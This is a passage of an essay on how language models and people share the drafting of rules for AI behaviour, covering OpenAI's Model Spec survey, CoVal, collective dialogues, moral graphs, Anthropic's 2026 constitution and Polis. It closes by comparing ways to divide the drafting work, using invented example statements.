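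OpenAI then looked for rules that would better fit people's rankings. It started where these differed most from the rankings that a model, the Model Spec Ranker, had produced from the Spec, and it drafted changes to the Spec in two ways.

In the "fully-automated loop", a reasoning model studied the disagreements, wrote a change to the Spec and had the Ranker rank the answers again under the new text. It kept the changes that brought the Ranker closer to the participants. In the "human-first loop", a researcher read the participants' responses and wrote the changes. A reasoning model then checked whether people's written reasons supported each change, contradicted it or were unrelated to it.

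A model worded some of the proposals, a researcher worded others, and participants worded none. OpenAI doesn't say which loop produced which proposal, and the research team reworked them by hand during internal reviews. People outside OpenAI therefore can't trace a proposal to its author, as they can with a sentence of the public constitution in Collective Constitutional AI.

The researcher sometimes noticed things the automated loop missed. From one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the AI to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read a million people's comments.

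The automated loop's test is also flawed because it rewards any text that makes the Ranker agree with the crowd. If people rank long refusals last because they find them preachy, a model might propose "Keep refusals short". Agreement would rise, but short refusals can be preachy too. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on how the Ranker interprets the Spec and could change with a different model.

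### What OpenAI adopted and what it declined

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications of what the Spec already intended and changes of principle. It was less willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules, which users and developers can't override.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, reproduces one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. It was unclear whether "general" described the audience or the subject, so a model might have refused to write a leaflet about a named candidate. The new wording allows content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician or party, as long as it doesn't exploit those characteristics.

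The same summary lists two proposals that many participants supported but OpenAI did not adopt. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and its help page *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits "individualized or segmented campaign messages" even if a person reviews them first. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said that it was open to this but wanted more work on safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec still barred models from writing erotica outside contexts such as science and art, with a note that the company was exploring how to permit it.

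OpenAI's caution about tailored political messages is defensible. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a single tailored message looks harmless even if a million of them from a campaign would not. But the company could have explained this risk to participants and asked them again. It used their judgments as evidence for its changes but never showed them the final proposals or let them vote on the changes, and it concedes that its reading of their views "may not perfectly match their intent".

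Under the October 2025 Spec, models should also treat remarks such as "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good" as possible signs of suicidal intent. This resembles what the researcher inferred from the survey, but the resemblance doesn't show that the survey caused the change. OpenAI's reviewers were also weighing changes already under way.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions that the company had already run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour. OpenAI does not appear to have published another round of proposed changes since August 2025. In March 2026, it wrote that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several things that prompt them to revise it.

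### Criteria for one answer at a time

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a second publication from the same survey, shows in more detail how a model merged what people wrote. It used the criteria that participants had rated and written for each prompt. Everyone rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The post calls these "pre-generated" without saying who wrote them, which suggests a model did. Participants could also add their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated those additions.

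After language models removed unusable entries, 986 prompts remained, with an average of 15.4 criteria each. If all six ready-made criteria were still among them, participants had written about nine of the 15. Hitzig and colleagues published this full list and a short one. For the short list, they used a language model and human review to merge overlapping criteria and choose up to four per prompt that had high ratings and didn't conflict.

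One prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. One criterion on the full list was that the model should discuss the possibility that such an income reduces the incentive to work, and treat it "as a serious consideration". Another was that it should consider an income that would prevent starvation without covering all of a person's bills, so that people would still want a job. The merged criterion is that the model should discuss work incentives, including how a subsistence-level income "can preserve incentives". This combines one person's concern with another person's solution and omits the requirement to take the concern seriously.

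Another prompt came from a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full list included one criterion that the AI should state a clear moral objection and another that it should keep a neutral tone "instead of scolding". Both had positive average ratings, but neither is on the short list, which tells the AI to warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements for men only. Most readers would use the short list, which leaves out the disagreement over whether a chatbot should moralise.

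The short list predicted people's preferences about as well as the full list. In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, participants ranked three answers to each prompt: the one the crowd had liked best in the first study and two rewrites of it. The order implied by the short list matched the crowd's order for 76 per cent of pairs, against 75 per cent for the full list. However, this test compares each list with the crowd's average ranking, so it can hardly detect the loss of a criterion that only a minority wanted. Hitzig and colleagues write that the short list often reflects their participants' dominant views.

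People who wrote their own criteria had an advantage in the scoring of the full list. The weight of a criterion is

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 also has a weight of 10, although nobody else has seen it. This weighting keeps unusual views from being outweighed, but it lets one person's idea count as much as one that 16 people considered and mildly supported.

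### A model drafts clauses and the public votes on them

In an earlier project, the public did vote on the finished rules. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. The work took three months and was part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input. Konya worked for Remesh, whose online discussion platform they used.

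Each set of guidelines took about two weeks and had five stages:

1. Between 250 and 300 Americans learned about the issue, answered open questions in writing, and voted on one another's answers.
2. GPT-4 turned the answers with the broadest support into 30 to 40 policy clauses, and the facilitators chose 7 to 15 of them.
3. Experts suggested improvements, and the facilitators revised the text.
4. A new group of 250 to 300 people commented, and the facilitators revised the text again.
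5. A further 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

Participants wrote the raw material, a model worded the clauses, facilitators and experts edited them, and the public approved the result. The facilitators had the most control over which clauses were included, since they discarded at least half of the ones the model wrote.

To find answers with broad support, Konya and colleagues scored each answer by its lowest level of agreement in any demographic group, such as an age group or the supporters of a party. High support in one group therefore can't make up for low support in another. Polis instead multiplies the agreement rates of all groups, so the two rules can rank answers differently. Suppose one answer has 95 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other, while a second answer has 86 and 85 per cent. The first scores higher under Polis's rule (0.76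 against 0.73), but the second scores higher under the lowest-group rule (85 against 80).

No participant could vote on hundreds of answers, so a statistical model estimated how each would have voted on those they hadn't seen. GPT-4 then summarised the best-supported answers and wrote clauses from the summary, the answers and two sample clauses the researchers thought well written. One sample told the AI to "maintain the highest epistemic standards", so GPT-4 was copying a professional policy style from the start.

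For each clause, the system also found the participant's answer that best justified it. GPT-4 rated how far the answer implied the clause, from 0 to 1, and the system multiplied this rating by the answer's support in the group that supported it least. In Konya and colleagues' example, the clause requires the AI to link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. Under the participant's narrower answer, the AI should prioritise reputable sources and stress the importance of seeing a professional when a user clearly intends to use vaccine information for a decision about their health. GPT-4 rated the implication at 0.8, and the lowest group's support was 0.6, so the clause scored 0.48.

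The clause drops the participant's condition and the advice to see a professional, and adds links and peer-reviewed studies. A reader can't see these changes from a score of 0.8, but can by comparing the clause with the participant's answer side by side, and the facilitators saw both. Few other processes have given their editors such an easy way to check a model's draft.

The final votes were favourable in all three cases. The table gives the percentage who supported each policy, overall and in the demographic group that supported it least.

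| Policy | Participants in all stages | Overall support | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | 75 | 70 |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | 81 | 75 |
| Vaccine information | 1,600 | 78 | 72 |

The vaccine policy had the support of 87 per cent of Democrats and 72 per cent of Republicans. The sample was not quite representative, since 7 per cent of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19 per cent of the US population, and participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general.

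Voters saw one policy with no alternative, so the figures show that they found it acceptable, not that they preferred it to another. In every case, more of them supported a policy after rating its clauses one by one than before. Careful reading may have reassured them, or agreeing with a series of reasonable sentences may have made it awkward to reject the whole policy.

Support varied more between clauses, from 63 to 95 per cent. In the medical policy, 81 per cent supported the clause that the AI should always make clear it isn't a doctor. A clause inspired by doctors, which ranked sources from medical society guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions, got 64 per cent. Expert editing may make a rule more precise but less popular, and someone has to decide whether precision or popularity matters more.

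The guidelines remained a demonstration. OpenAI doesn't appear to have adopted them as they stood, although its own work on public input continued.

### Interviews that end in a card

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group, had a chatbot interview people instead of summarising a group's views. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes the method, called moral graph elicitation, which starts with a difficult question a user might ask an AI. The chatbot asks a participant how the AI should respond and why. It then writes a "values card", a short description of what the person thinks is worth paying attention to in such a situation, and the person confirms it or asks for changes.

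Participants then compare cards written for other people. They judge whether someone who moved from one card to another would have become wiser in a given situation. Each judgement that they would adds an arrow from the first card to the wiser one in a network called the moral graph, and the arrow also records the situation. For example, one card on health questions might be about trusting expert advice, and another about understanding the advice well enough to question it. If many people judge that moving from the first to the second makes someone wiser, the second card ranks higher.

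In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. Participants also overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said they better understood what mattered to them.

In this approach, the model words every candidate statement, but it bases each one on an interview with a single participant, who then checks it. People can check a statement of their own view far more easily than a group statement meant to represent a thousand opinions. The weak point is the interview, because we can't tell from an endorsement whether the chatbot drew out a value the participant already held or suggested it. Participants also don't see how the chatbot would have worded the same answers on another day.

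A values card also describes what an AI should consider without specifying how it should behave, as a rule would. A developer would therefore need a further step to train a model on the graph, and no developer appears to have done this for a widely used chatbot.

### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Staff can also share the drafting with models and leave the public out. Anthropic's 2026 constitution is the work of a small group of named employees, and the company did not put it to a public vote. It consulted earlier Claude models and outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology. The acknowledgements credit several Claude models with feedback on drafts and, in many cases, first-draft text.

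Consulting Claude about its constitution goes further than the Constitutional AI method of 2022, in which people picked the principles and a model only applied them. The argument for consulting Claude is that a model that will learn from a text can point out passages it would read in two ways. But Claude learned its views on good behaviour from Anthropic's earlier training, so its approval isn't strong evidence that the rules are right, as Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution.

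Claude's objections are more useful than its agreement, because training pushes it to agree. Even so, a model can't object on behalf of people it has never heard from. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI asked for an AI that is accessible to people with disabilities, which none of the organisers' seed statements mentioned. A model that shared the organisers' assumptions could easily have missed it too.

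### Language models inside Polis

The developers of Polis considered using language models on the platform. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small, Vendrov and colleagues tested Claude on tasks involved in running a consultation, such as moderating statements and summarising the results. They presented the model as an aid to the people who run consultations, and thought summaries were its most promising use.

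They also found that the limit on how much text the model could read at once greatly affected quality, which is probably why they had Claude work from its own summary in the Bowling Green experiment instead of the residents' full comments. Current models can read all 1,127 statements submitted to Collective Constitutional AI at once, so organisers no longer need an intermediate summary, the step where Bowling Green's complaints about cable prices were lost.

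Small and colleagues discussed both the risks and the benefits of using language models on Polis. Predicting people's votes is probably riskier than summarising their statements, because Polis forms its opinion groups from votes. A bad summary misleads readers, but they can still check the original statements. If organisers mixed predicted votes with real ones, prediction errors could move people between groups and change which statements pass. Organisers can reduce this risk by counting only real votes and using predictions only to decide which statement a person sees next.

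### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose three people are writing rules for how a chatbot handles health questions. One writes, "It shouldn't play doctor." Another writes, "Don't just tell me to see a doctor, I can't afford one." The third writes, "say so when your guessing about health". The table shows what voters might see if people and models divided the drafting in different ways. All the texts are invented.

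| Division of labour | Candidate statements |
|---|---|
| People write, a model merges | "The AI should not play doctor, and should say when it is guessing about health."<br>"Don't just tell me to see a doctor, I can't afford one." |
| A model drafts, people edit | "The AI should give general health information and recommend seeing a professional, and say what to do if the user can't see one." |
| People's and a model's statements compete without labels | The three original statements<br>"The AI should give general health information and recommend seeing a professional." |
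| Several models draft | "The AI should give general health information and recommend seeing a professional."<br>"The AI should ask what care the user can get before giving health advice." |

**People write and a model merges.** This keeps most of the participants' words, and every statement on the slate starts from something a participant wrote. But merging bundles separate ideas, so a voter who wants the chatbot to admit when it is guessing, but is happy for it to play doctor, can no longer say so. The model also decides which statements count as duplicates. If it treated "shouldn't play doctor" and "don't just tell me to see a doctor" as both being about the limits of medical advice, it might merge them into "The AI should support users without replacing a doctor", and the complaint about the cost of seeing a doctor would be lost.

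Organisers could avoid this by having the model group similar statements without rewriting them, pick one participant's sentence to stand for each group, and list the others underneath. Voters would have to put up with some rough grammar. As on Polis, a view would be missing if nobody who held it had written a statement.

**A model drafts and people edit.** Editing is easier than writing from scratch. In the table's example, the last clause was added because the person who couldn't afford a doctor read the draft and objected. But people mostly correct what is already in a draft. This one doesn't mention guessing, and the person who cared about that might not notice.

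Somebody also has to reconcile the edits. This is easy with a values card, since only one person edits it. When Konya and colleagues asked 250 to 300 people to comment on a draft policy, the facilitators decided which comments led to changes. A model can do this job instead, but on Community Notes, Grok adopted hardly any suggestions that expressed a value judgement. Participants could also vote on conflicting edits as rival candidate statements, though that makes the process longer.

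Participants and a model can both write statements, which people then vote on without being told who wrote each one. A participant whose statement a model has smoothed over can still vote for the original. If the model's statement wins, organisers know that people preferred it to what they had written themselves, which they couldn't learn if only participants or only the model wrote the statements.

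A model can add so many statements that they crowd out the others. If a model had added 1,000 statements to the 275 in Collective Constitutional AI and people had seen a random selection, only about 7 of the 34 that the average participant voted on would have come from the original 275. With 25 model-drafted statements, it would have been about 31. Capping the model's share therefore matters as much as the quality of its drafts. Organisers should also tell voters that a model wrote some of the statements, even if they don't reveal which ones until the vote is over. Some voters will guess from the style anyway, and a participant who finds out afterwards may feel tricked.

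**Several models can draft the statements**, so that one model's habits don't shape the whole slate. In the example, the second model's draft includes asking what care the user can get, which responds to the complaint about cost better than the first model's draft does. A group that saw only the first draft might never have considered that idea.

Using more models helps less than it seems to, because they were trained on much of the same text. Suppose each model's slant combines a shared part of 8 points with an individual part of 6 points in a random direction. One model will typically be off by 10 points (the square root of 8² + 6²). Averaging four models halves the individual part to 3 points but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the total falls only to about 8.5. It would fall to 5 if the four slants were independent. Similarly, in Flechtner's simulated discussions, the agents' opinions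 were only about half as far apart as people's even when models from different companies were mixed.

Organisers would also need a rule for choosing among the models' drafts. If another model chose, its preferences would still shape the slate. Organisers could instead let each model submit the same number of statements and leave the choice to voters, who would then have more to read. Or they could give each model submissions from different participants, so that the drafts differ because the participants do.
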